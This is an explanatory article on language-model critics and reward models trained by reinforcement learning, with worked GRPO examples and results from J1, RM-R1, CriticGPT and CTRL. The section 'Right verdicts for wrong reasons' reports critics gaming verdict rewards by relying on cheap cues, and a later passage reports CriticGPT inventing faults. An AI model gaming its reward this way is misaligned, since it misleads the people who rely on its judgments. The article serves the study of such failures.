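# Critic models trained by reinforcement learning, and their use in choosing among language model outputs

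## What a critic model is and why one is needed

A critic model is a language model trained to judge what another model has written. Its simplest use is to choose among several answers to the same request. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a short program that merges overlapping bookings in a calendar. Language models pick their words partly at random, so sixteen attempts give sixteen different programs. If each has a 20% chance of working, sending the first one satisfies the user 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the sixteen works is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. This figure assumes the attempts are independent, which makes it too high, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Even so, the sixteen probably include a working program, and the difficulty is identifying it.

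The model that writes the programs is the generator, and each program is a candidate. The critic reads the request and a candidate, then returns a verdict (right or wrong), a score, or a written critique that names and explains the faults. In best-of-N selection, the system samples N candidates and keeps the one the critic scores highest. The critic is correct when its judgment matches the ground truth, which may come from a test suite, a known answer or expert labels.

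A reward model is a model that gives an output a number standing for its quality, so a critic that returns scores is also a reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design. Engineers take a language model, add a small layer that produces a single number, and train it on pairs of answers to the same request, where people preferred one of the two. If the answers score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer A is

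$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted chance of about 73% of being preferred. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. These scores can therefore be used to rank sixteen candidate answers to one request, but not to judge whether the best one is good enough to send. Lambert also lists outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

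None of these needs to write any criticism, though a critic that reasons in text can also end with a number. A score can be computed even when the critic only answers yes or no. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked a model whether an answer had flaws. Instead of sampling a reply, they took the model's probabilities for the two possible replies and computed $\Pr[\text{Yes}] / (\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}])$.

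A prompted judge is a general language model that is instructed to judge but not trained to do so. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which tells the model to be impartial, ignore the two answers' length and order, explain briefly, and then name a winner or a tie. The model may not follow these instructions. Much of the evidence on open-ended writing comes from prompted judges, and it does not necessarily apply to trained critics.

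### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating loop with three stages. The model generates outputs for a batch of prompts, the outputs are scored, and a training step changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This requires a way to score outputs, but no examples of ideal ones. A critic can be trained the same way as a generator, but its outputs are judgments rather than answers, so the reward has to measure how good each judgment was.

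A raw reward is a poor guide to how much training should raise or lower an output's probability, because a score of 0.6 may be excellent on a difficult prompt and weak on an easy one. The algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It collects a batch of outputs and then makes several rounds of updates on that batch, which is economical but risky, since one oversized update can wreck the model. PPO compares the probability of each action under the new model with its probability under the old one. (For a language model, an action is a token, meaning a word or piece of a word.) Calling that ratio $\rho$ and the advantage $A$, PPO maximizes

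$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, and neither does lowering a bad action's probability by more than 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that random behavior gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

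PPO estimates what was "expected" with a learned value function, which reinforcement learning has long called the critic. In Besta and colleagues' definition, this critic takes a prompt and an unfinished output and predicts the average reward that the model in training will collect if it continues from there. It needs constant retraining because that model keeps changing. A critic model in the sense of the opening example judges the output itself, usually a finished one, and is still useful after the generator's training has ended. Engineers call GRPO, the next algorithm, "critic-free" because it has no learned value function, but they also use it to train critic models.

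Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It drops the value function, which is typically about as large as the model in training, and estimates the expected reward by brute force. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a generator with 7 billion parameters, sampling 64 answers per question. A reward model scored the answers, and it had been trained on labeled solutions, not by reinforcement learning. The generator's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Training also raised the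 accuracy of the majority answer among K samples, but not the chance that at least one of them was correct. It therefore mostly made the generator more likely to give correct answers that it could already find. A critic has a similar effect without changing the generator, by choosing among its answers.

Suppose GRPO is used to train a critic. The critic reads a program that fails its tests and samples four verdicts. Three correctly say "wrong" and one mistakenly says "correct". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each right verdict gets an advantage of $0.25 / 0.433 \approx +0.58$, and the mistaken one gets $-0.75 / 0.433 \approx -1.73$. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.5, gives +0.5 and −1.5.) The mistaken verdict's advantage is three times the size of each right verdict's, and the four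 advantages sum to zero. If all four verdicts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the critic would have learned nothing from the rewards.

### What supplies the ground truth

The rewards in that example came from a test suite, so the task is formal, meaning that a program can check the result. Writing a proof in a language such as Lean is also formal, because a computer checks every step. School mathematics is formal only in its final answer, because a program can compare two numbers but cannot check whether the reasoning was sound. An informal task is one whose quality only a reader can judge, such as writing an essay, giving advice or drafting a research proposal. Besta and colleagues make much the same distinction for rewards, using "verifiable" only for those that come from an automatic check, not from another model's assessment.

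As sources of labels for training a critic, test suites and human readers differ mainly in speed and consistency. A test suite can label a million candidates overnight and gives the same label if run again, while readers are slow and disagree with each other. When Saunders and colleagues had people compare summaries or critiques of summaries, the agreement rate was around 75% in both cases.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose fall in between. Whether a step follows is a matter of fact, as correctness is in code, but no program checks the prose directly, so someone who knows the subject has to read it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended problems in frontier mathematics, relies on human annotators, who labeled each step of solutions written by three models.

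### Whether judging is easier than producing

A critic that judges outputs only slightly better than chance is already more useful than picking one at random. But the hope that a critic can keep up with a strong generator, or supervise one, depends on judging outputs being easier than producing them.

The usual argument that judging is easier than producing is that a producer must find a good answer among a vast number of bad ones, while a judge is given an answer to assess. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable checker can also produce answers, by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. The difference between the two abilities is the work that search takes. Where no exact check exists, the judge only approximates quality, so using it to choose among answers raises their average quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

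Measurements mostly agree, but they need careful interpretation. *Hard2Verify* prompted its three generators to judge the steps of their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. A judge that accepts every step is right about exactly the share of steps that are correct, so this result by itself shows little more than that the models did better than blind acceptance.

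Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, allow for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the likelier verdict. They also argue that there are at least three different gaps, which concern facts (recognizing a name is easier than recalling it), computation (checking a solution is easier than finding one) and taste (people recognize great prose that they could never write). To study the gap for facts, they trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tracked when each model could state a fact and when it could confirm one. Across the model families, the models could confirm a fact before they could state it, even though none had any training as a judge.

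In one case from the same experiments, judging was the weaker skill. The researchers rewrote the training sentences so that the disease had a different cure, then trained the models further. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new one and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to check a proposed cure, they accepted both. The new sentences did not include a statement that the old answer had become false, and new information in the real world seldom includes one either. A critic built on such a model would accept an outdated candidate answer that the model would not give if asked directly.

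*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 as a prompted judge of a smaller model's answers to the hardest MATH problems. Without reference answers, its agreement with the ground truth was 0.72 on Scott's π, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. With reference answers it reached 0.98, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.97. So a good part of the difficulty of judging was knowing the correct answer, which the producer also has to work out, and a critic choosing among new candidates has no reference answer to consult.

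At least one result suggests that judging can be harder than generating. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which treats easier judging as the working premise of best-of-N, discusses a finding that models were better at writing test oracles (statements of what a program should output) than at telling which of the oracles they were given were correct. One plausible reason is that a model can choose an easy oracle to write but has to judge whichever ones it is given. The gap between judging and generating also changes as generators improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired fifteen general models as judges with fifteen as generators, found that strong generators' errors were harder to catch because the rest of the solution was consistent with an early slip and so looked well structured.

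### Where the method came from

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced selection by a trained judge to language-model mathematics, and stated outright the assumption that judging a solution is easier than producing one. Cobbe and colleagues wrote a set of 8,500 school problems, GSM8K, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator. They labeled each solution by its final answer alone, so one with bad reasoning counted as correct if its answer was right. They then trained a verifier on these labels by supervised learning, without reinforcement learning. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The gains grew up to about 400 candidates and then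 shrank, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of really checking the work.

A year later, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of short summaries, again by supervised learning, using critiques that people had written. Readers who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers working alone. When the summary's writer had deliberately planted a flaw, readers found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summary's writer considered about the same share of readers' critiques valid in both cases (71% with help, 73% without), so the extra flaws they found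 were not just noise.

The same work compared three abilities of one model: writing a summary, recognizing that a summary is flawed, and identifying the flaw. The model was better at recognizing flawed summaries than at identifying their flaws, and larger models did not close this gap. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, it was better at identifying flaws than at recognizing that an answer was flawed. Saunders and colleagues also warned that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For example, checking advice on how to solve climate change raises economic questions as hard as the original one. They did not know whether their encouraging trends would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained by reinforcement learning. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic that reviews code.

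## Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a critic on any question whose correct verdict is already known. For example, if there is a record of which story readers preferred, a program can check whether the critic picked the same one, even though no program can tell whether a story is good. As with school mathematics problems, the program checks only the final answer, so the critic can reason in any way. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant way to train language models as judges.

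Take the calendar request again, with one program that passes its tests and one that fails. The critic receives the request and both programs, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as the letter A or B. A program extracts the letter and compares it with the label, which here comes from the tests. The critic makes several attempts at the same pair, and GRPO updates it from their rewards. With $v$ for the verdict and $v^*$ for the label, the reward is

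$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = v^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it does not distinguish between choosing a criterion and checking whether the program meets it. Hong and colleagues argue that this works well when the criterion is obvious, as correctness is for code. It gives little guidance when the hard part is choosing the criterion, as it often is with an essay or a piece of advice.

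### Variants of the reward

Some systems give +1 for a right verdict and −1, rather than 0, for a wrong one. Under GRPO this should change nothing, because the advantages are the same either way. But when Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a negative reward for wrong verdicts in *J1*, their critic's scores rose 2.9 points on one benchmark and fell 6.3 on another. The second benchmark has only 205 pairs, so the drop amounts to about 13 pairs. Unless the training code treated unreadable verdicts differently, these shifts are probably noise between training runs, so a lead of two or three points for one critic over another may be noise too.

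When the label is a score, the reward can fall with the distance between the critic's score $s$ and the labeled score $s^*$:

$$R = -|s - s^*|$$

If the label is 8, a critic that answers 7 loses one point and a critic that answers 2 loses six. GRPO can therefore learn from a group of attempts with different answers even if none of them is exactly 8. But an unsure critic does best by giving the median of the scores it considers possible, so its scores tend to cluster in the middle of the scale.

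*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule for its critic, DeepSeek-GRM, which scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. When the critic reads several answers to one request, it receives a reward of +1 if the best answer scores strictly higher than all the others. When it reads a single answer, it receives +1 only if its score equals the label. Any other result, including a tie for first place, gets −1. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) applies a similar rule to a model that writes grading criteria for a fixed judge. The criteria receive a reward of 1 only if they are well formed and lead the judge to score the preferred answer higher.

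A verdict that the program cannot read is useless, so some rewards penalize malformed output. *ConsistRM* (2026) sets the penalty at −5. Under GRPO, a penalty this large can reinforce wrong verdicts. Suppose four attempts produce two right verdicts, one wrong verdict and one malformed output, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and −5. The mean is −0.75, so the wrong verdict counts as better than average and the update makes it more likely. The effect disappears once the critic has learned the format. Whitehouse and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from a format reward. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) saw no significant difference, because their models had already learned the format in an earlier stage of training. Liu and colleagues dropped the format reward and instead raised the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

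### Judging one candidate or two at a time

A pairwise critic reads two candidates and picks the better one, while a pointwise critic scores each candidate separately. To find the best of sixteen candidates, a pointwise critic needs sixteen readings. A pairwise critic needs fifteen comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 120 if it compares every pair. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compared a knockout with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, on eight candidate solutions per MATH problem. With a 32-billion-parameter critic, the Elo ratings selected a correct solution 90.3% of the time and the knockout 90.0%, so the extra comparisons improved accuracy only slightly.

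Pairwise critics also show position bias, meaning that the verdict depends on which candidate comes first. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used as a prompted judge. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, it was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. Similar accuracy in the two orders can hide inconsistent verdicts. On a larger set, the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the judge was right about 54% of the time in each order, but it was right in both orders on only 30.2% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

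Whitehouse and colleagues trained versions of J1 from this model to reduce the bias. A version trained on both orders of every pair judged 39.1% of PPE pairs correctly in both orders. A version rewarded only when both verdicts were right reached 43.9%, though it still changed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs when the order changed. A pointwise J1 did better, scoring the right answer higher on 53.8% of pairs and tying on 9.4%. The gap was narrower at 70 billion parameters, where the pointwise critic reached 65.0% and a pairwise one trained on both orders reached 61.2%.

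The pointwise J1 learned from the same pairs, with no labeled scores. It scored the two answers separately, and both attempts earned a reward if the preferred answer scored higher. This shared reward doesn't show which score was wrong when the two were in the wrong order. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) instead compares each sampled score for one answer with the average of the scores sampled for the other, so that every score gets its own reward.

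A consistency bonus that multiplies rewards can affect GRPO training only if the multiplier differs between attempts at the same prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) included a bonus that doubled the reward of every correct verdict on a pair if the majority verdict was right in both orders, then showed algebraically that GRPO cancels it. Doubling every reward in a group also doubles the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In the earlier example of three right verdicts and one mistaken one, rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 0 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0.

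### Where the labels come from

The reward is highest when the verdict matches the label, so the critic learns to predict labels, including wrong ones. Random errors do limited harm. If someone flipped 10% of the labels at random, the true verdict would still earn the reward 90% of the time and would remain the best choice. Systematic errors are worse. If the labelers tend to prefer the longer answer even when it is wrong, a critic that does the same earns more reward than one that judges correctly.

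Questions with known answers give the cleanest labels. *Reward Reasoning Model* sampled solutions to such questions from models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, checked them by rule, and built 180,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. As with Cobbe and colleagues' labels, a solution with bad reasoning can be labelled correct if it happens to reach the right answer. Errors from such small models may also be easier to spot than those of a strong generator.

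Human preferences can be used for tasks with no known answer, but they reflect the labelers' disagreements and habits. For creative writing, Raychev and colleagues used pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counted the story with more votes as better. The dataset's makers had filtered the pairs by length and posting time, presumably because these also affect votes.

A third method is to produce a worse answer on purpose. For 17,000 of J1's 22,000 training pairs, a language model altered a real user's request and answered the altered version, and that answer was labeled the worse one. The method is cheap and needs no human labelers. However, an answer to a slightly altered request may suit the original just as well, and if the alteration is large, the critic only has to notice that the answer is off topic. J1's results partly support this concern. The 70-billion-parameter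 critic gained 7.2 points over its base model on PPE pairs judged by correctness but only 0.4 on pairs labeled by human preference, though the smaller J1 gained 3.9 on the preference pairs. The other 5,000 training pairs came from MATH and may account for much of the gain on correctness.

Finally, a stronger model can supply the labels, as GPT-4o did for 80,000 of the pairs in *Reward Reasoning Model*. The stronger model's errors then pass to the critic. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on the Reddit votes by supervised learning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts as labels for smaller critics, and the best 4-billion-parameter critic agreed with the large judge 83.2% of the time. If the two models' errors were independent, the small critic would agree with the votes on about 69% of the pairs ($0.79 \times 0.832 + 0.21 \times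 0.168$).

A critic may be trained without any human judgment. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge for Indian languages trained on answers from two models and labels from a third, and states that nobody has validated the judge against human preferences in those languages. *ConsistRM* uses no human labels and rewards a critic for being consistent with itself. This reward cannot correct a mistake that the critic makes every time.

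### From supervised critics to reinforcement learning

In 2024 several groups trained critics to write text before giving a score, but did not use reinforcement learning to reward their verdicts. Generative verifiers judge by ordinary text prediction. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a version in which the model is asked whether an answer is good, and the score is the log-probability of the reply "yes". Critique-out-Loud writes a critique, then an added layer computes a score from the answer and the critique. Critic-RM works in much the same way, but is trained on the model's own critiques, filtered for agreement with human preferences.

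A critic's score may depend very little on the critique it writes. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the older Critique-out-Loud design on the base model of DeepSeek-GRM and compared the two on four sets of benchmark pairs. With one critique per input, Critique-out-Loud was slightly more accurate on average, at 68.5% against 67.9%. Combining the scores from eight critiques raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, against 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM, because its scores barely changed even when the critiques differed a lot.

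The main critics of 2025 instead generate their verdict or score as text and are trained with GRPO, using rewards for correct verdicts. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of responses covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Critic | Base model | Training pairs | Reward | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 27B | 237,000 | +1 if the best answer scores highest, else −1 | 84.5% after supervised stage, 86.0% after RL |
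| RM-R1, Chen and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 32B | Up to 98,000 public pairs, plus 8,700 worked judgments | +1 or −1 | 85.8% before training, 91.4% after |
| J1, Whitehouse and colleagues | Llama 3.3, 70B | 22,000 synthetic | 1 or 0 | 85.4% before training, 93.3% after |
| RRM, *Reward Reasoning Model* | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 420,000 | +1 or −1 | 91.2% after training |

The rows differ in base model and data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. RM-R1 has the most elaborate procedure. It instructs the critic to sort each request into "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning request, the critic solves the problem itself before looking for errors in the candidates. For a chat request, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. Before the reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the critic on worked judgments written by stronger models, a step called distillation. Plain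 reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in their experiments, raising RewardBench accuracy from 85.8% to 89.5%. The criteria, the sorting and the distillation together added another 1.9 points. Even so, they conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient.

More recent critics can judge in more formats. TIR-Judge, from *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learns to write and run code while it judges. It is trained to judge single answers, pairs and longer lists, and one version is trained without distillation.

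### What reinforcement learning adds over supervised training

Most comparisons between critics trained by reinforcement learning and supervised critics mix two changes, because the former also reason before giving a verdict and the latter often don't. The results in RM-R1 partly separate the two effects. Averaged over three benchmarks, supervised training on bare verdicts reached 77.4% with the full dataset. Distillation of written reasoning reached 79.2% with only 9,000 examples, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 81.2%. So roughly half of the gain over supervised training on bare verdicts came before reinforcement learning.

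*Reward Reasoning Model* also trained a critic on the same data to answer without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning critic scored 7.4 points higher on RewardBench's reasoning questions (98.3% against 90.9%) but 4 points lower on its difficult chat questions. Overall, it led by less than one point.

Comparing J1 with an earlier critic, EvalPlanner, is cleaner in this respect because both reason and were trained on the same 22,000 pairs. EvalPlanner used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse outputs instead of scoring new attempts throughout training. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 5.7 points higher on PPE. At 70 billion, it scored only 1.7 points higher on PPE, and EvalPlanner scored half a point higher on RewardBench.

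Raychev and colleagues found a much larger effect in creative writing. Their 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the large judge's labels 60.0% of the time before training. Distilling the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised this to 64.7%, and STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning, raised it to 60.7%. GRPO raised it to 83.2%. Supervised training on verdicts alone also helped substantially, but critics trained with GRPO did better at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Imitating a larger model's reasoning may therefore be a poor way for a small critic to learn the labelers' preferences.

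The benefit seems to depend on the task. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, report that supervised training helps judges less as more of the cases require reasoning, and that reinforcement learning does better on such cases. *J4R* (2025) points out that this comparison used two non-reasoning benchmarks. On subjective questions, Hong and colleagues beat verdict rewards by 2 to 9 points by showing a copy of the critic the human labeler's stated reason and training the critic to match that copy's predictions token by token. Verdict rewards remained competitive on objective questions.

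Researchers also disagree about which models can learn this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports failing to train a critic from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, and concludes that the starting model must already reason before it answers. But Whitehouse and colleagues trained the larger J1 from the same model, so the failure was probably due more to the particular recipe or data than to the model.

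### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

With two possible verdicts, a guess earns the full reward half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A critic can be rewarded for labeling a program faulty even if the bug it describes doesn't exist, as long as the program fails for another reason. Chen and colleagues print a judgment by RM-R1 that may be a mild example. The critic compared two lists of sickle-cell symptoms and correctly rejected one, partly because that list included vision loss, which the critic described as atypical. But eye damage is a well-known complication of the disease.

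Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges give the same reasons as experts. They split experts' written explanations of their preferences into separate reasons, then had a language model count how many of these appeared among a judge's own reasons. In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. Two prompted judges, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, both picked the answer that the expert preferred. o3 checked the lengths and gave three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them, and praised the answer for its emoji and its heading, which included the words "Under 100 Characters".

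Wang and colleagues then trained critics with GRPO and found that rewarding correct verdicts made the critics' reasons worse. The share of expert reasons that the critic recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, it fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The share of the critic's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. This is probably because careful checking takes many tokens and changes few verdicts, so training favors cues that take fewer tokens.

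Their remedy multiplies two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The critic gets a higher reward when it lists the expert's reasons, and when it lists them early. It gets no reward if its verdict is wrong or if none of its reasons match the expert's. The share of expert reasons that the critic recovered rose to 37.2%. A 14-billion-parameter critic's verdicts averaged 82.9% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% when only verdicts were rewarded. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the critic's verdicts began to contradict its own arguments. For mathematical proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a second model to penalize the critic for inventing faults.

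Matching an expert's reasons is an imperfect test, since a critic may notice a real fault that the expert missed. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks a critic's reasons without a reference. Other language models assess whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the critique covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows. When critiques reach the same correct verdict, the better-supported one becomes the preferred training example. Sun and colleagues used supervised training and DPO, not reinforcement learning on new attempts. Their 8-billion-parameter critic scored 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone. A pair counted as correct only if the critic judged it correctly in both orders.

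## Rewarding a critic for useful written criticism

A reward for correct verdicts does not measure whether the written critique is useful. If the calendar program fails its tests, a critic that answers "wrong" earns the full reward whether or not it explains that the program does not merge two bookings that meet at noon. Researchers have therefore tried to reward the critique itself. Some ask people to rate it. Others give it to the generator, ask for a revised answer, and check whether the revision is correct.

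### CriticGPT and human ratings

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model to review code written by ChatGPT. Its critiques consist of quoted passages from the answer, with a comment on each. In one example, a function had to refuse any file outside the folder "/safedir", but it only checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name would pass this check. It also criticized the function for opening files in read-only mode, one of several issues whose severity it overstated.

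Rating a critique is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. The rater may not be able to check an obscure claim, or may not notice that the critique missed the worst bug. Contractors who compared the same two critiques of ordinary code often disagreed about which was better. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.

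The contractor who had planted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor recorded whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other severe problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and rated its overall quality. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, according to automated evaluations with GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreements among raters produced a poorer reward model.

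A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. CriticGPT manages this trade-off with a search after training. The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic quote another passage and repeats the process, for four rounds in all. The first round yields four critiques and each later round yields eight, so the total is $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$. The system returns the critique with the highest value of

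$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is a setting that the user chooses. A larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs and invent more. This is a form of best-of-N selection applied to critiques instead of answers.

To test critics on natural errors, McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT answers in which a human rater had already found a clear fault. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and to those of a prompted ChatGPT 62.7% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per review. This test omits the errors that people fail to notice, where a critic would be most valuable. On planted bugs, which are harder for people to spot, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80%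 of the time.

A larger model would also catch more bugs without special training. McAleese and colleagues estimated, by extending the trend across model sizes, that a prompted ChatGPT would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT. This estimate applies to CriticGPT without the added search, tested on the kind of bug it was trained on. On natural errors, the same version was less thorough than the prompted ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to ignore types of error that contractors rarely planted. Adding the search made its critiques more thorough again.

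### People working with the critic

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were much more thorough than those contractors wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own critiques, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. The contractors helped mainly by removing false claims. Raters preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, about the same rate as for CriticGPT's own critiques.

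These ratings do not show whether a critique helps someone choose the right answer. McAleese and colleagues tested this on difficult competition problems, using pairs of programs in which one passed its tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing program, with a critique of each but no way to run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. The critic was an early version without the search, and it wrote only one critique per program, whereas the researchers had sampled many programs to find wrong ones that could fool people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a critic with highly rated critiques will be good at selection.

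Written criticism can also reveal faults that a verdict alone misses. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found the opposite for summaries, where the model recognized flawed answers more easily than it identified their flaws.

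### Rewarding the revised answer

Human ratings are expensive, and a rater may reward a critique for sounding convincing. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, instead rewarded a critic for its effect on GPT-3, a generator more than 200 times its size that they could not retrain. Given a plan for putting soap in a dishwasher, for example, the critic might point out that the dispenser has to be opened first. GPT-3 then revised the plan, and the critic's reward was the overlap between the revision and a reference answer:

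$$R = \frac{\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{ROUGE-2} + \text{ROUGE-L}}{3}$$

The three terms measure shared words, shared word pairs and the longest sequence of words in common. After supervised training on example critiques, the critic was trained with PPO. Akyürek and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 10% over other ways of producing critiques across planning, summarization and sorting words alphabetically. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, because a good plan worded differently gets a low score, and a missing step may lower the score very little.

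For code, a test suite provides a better measure. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called CTRL. The critic reads a problem $x$ and a program $y$, then samples several critiques $c_i$. A fixed generator revises the program once for each critique, and the tests supply the rewards:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the revision } y_i' \text{ passes every test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

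GRPO then reinforces the critiques that led to better revisions than other critiques of the same program. These rewards are noisy, because the generator may find the bug despite a useless critique or fail to fix it despite an excellent one. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its value function estimated a critique's worth poorly, and training was unstable.

An untrained model rarely writes a critique that leads to a successful repair, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They showed the model the test results, had it write critiques based on them, and then trained it to write the same critiques without seeing the results.

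The table shows the results of Qwen2.5-Coder revising its own programs once on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. "Repaired" and "spoiled" are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Repaired | Spoiled | Passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL, supervised stage only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
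| CTRL, after reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

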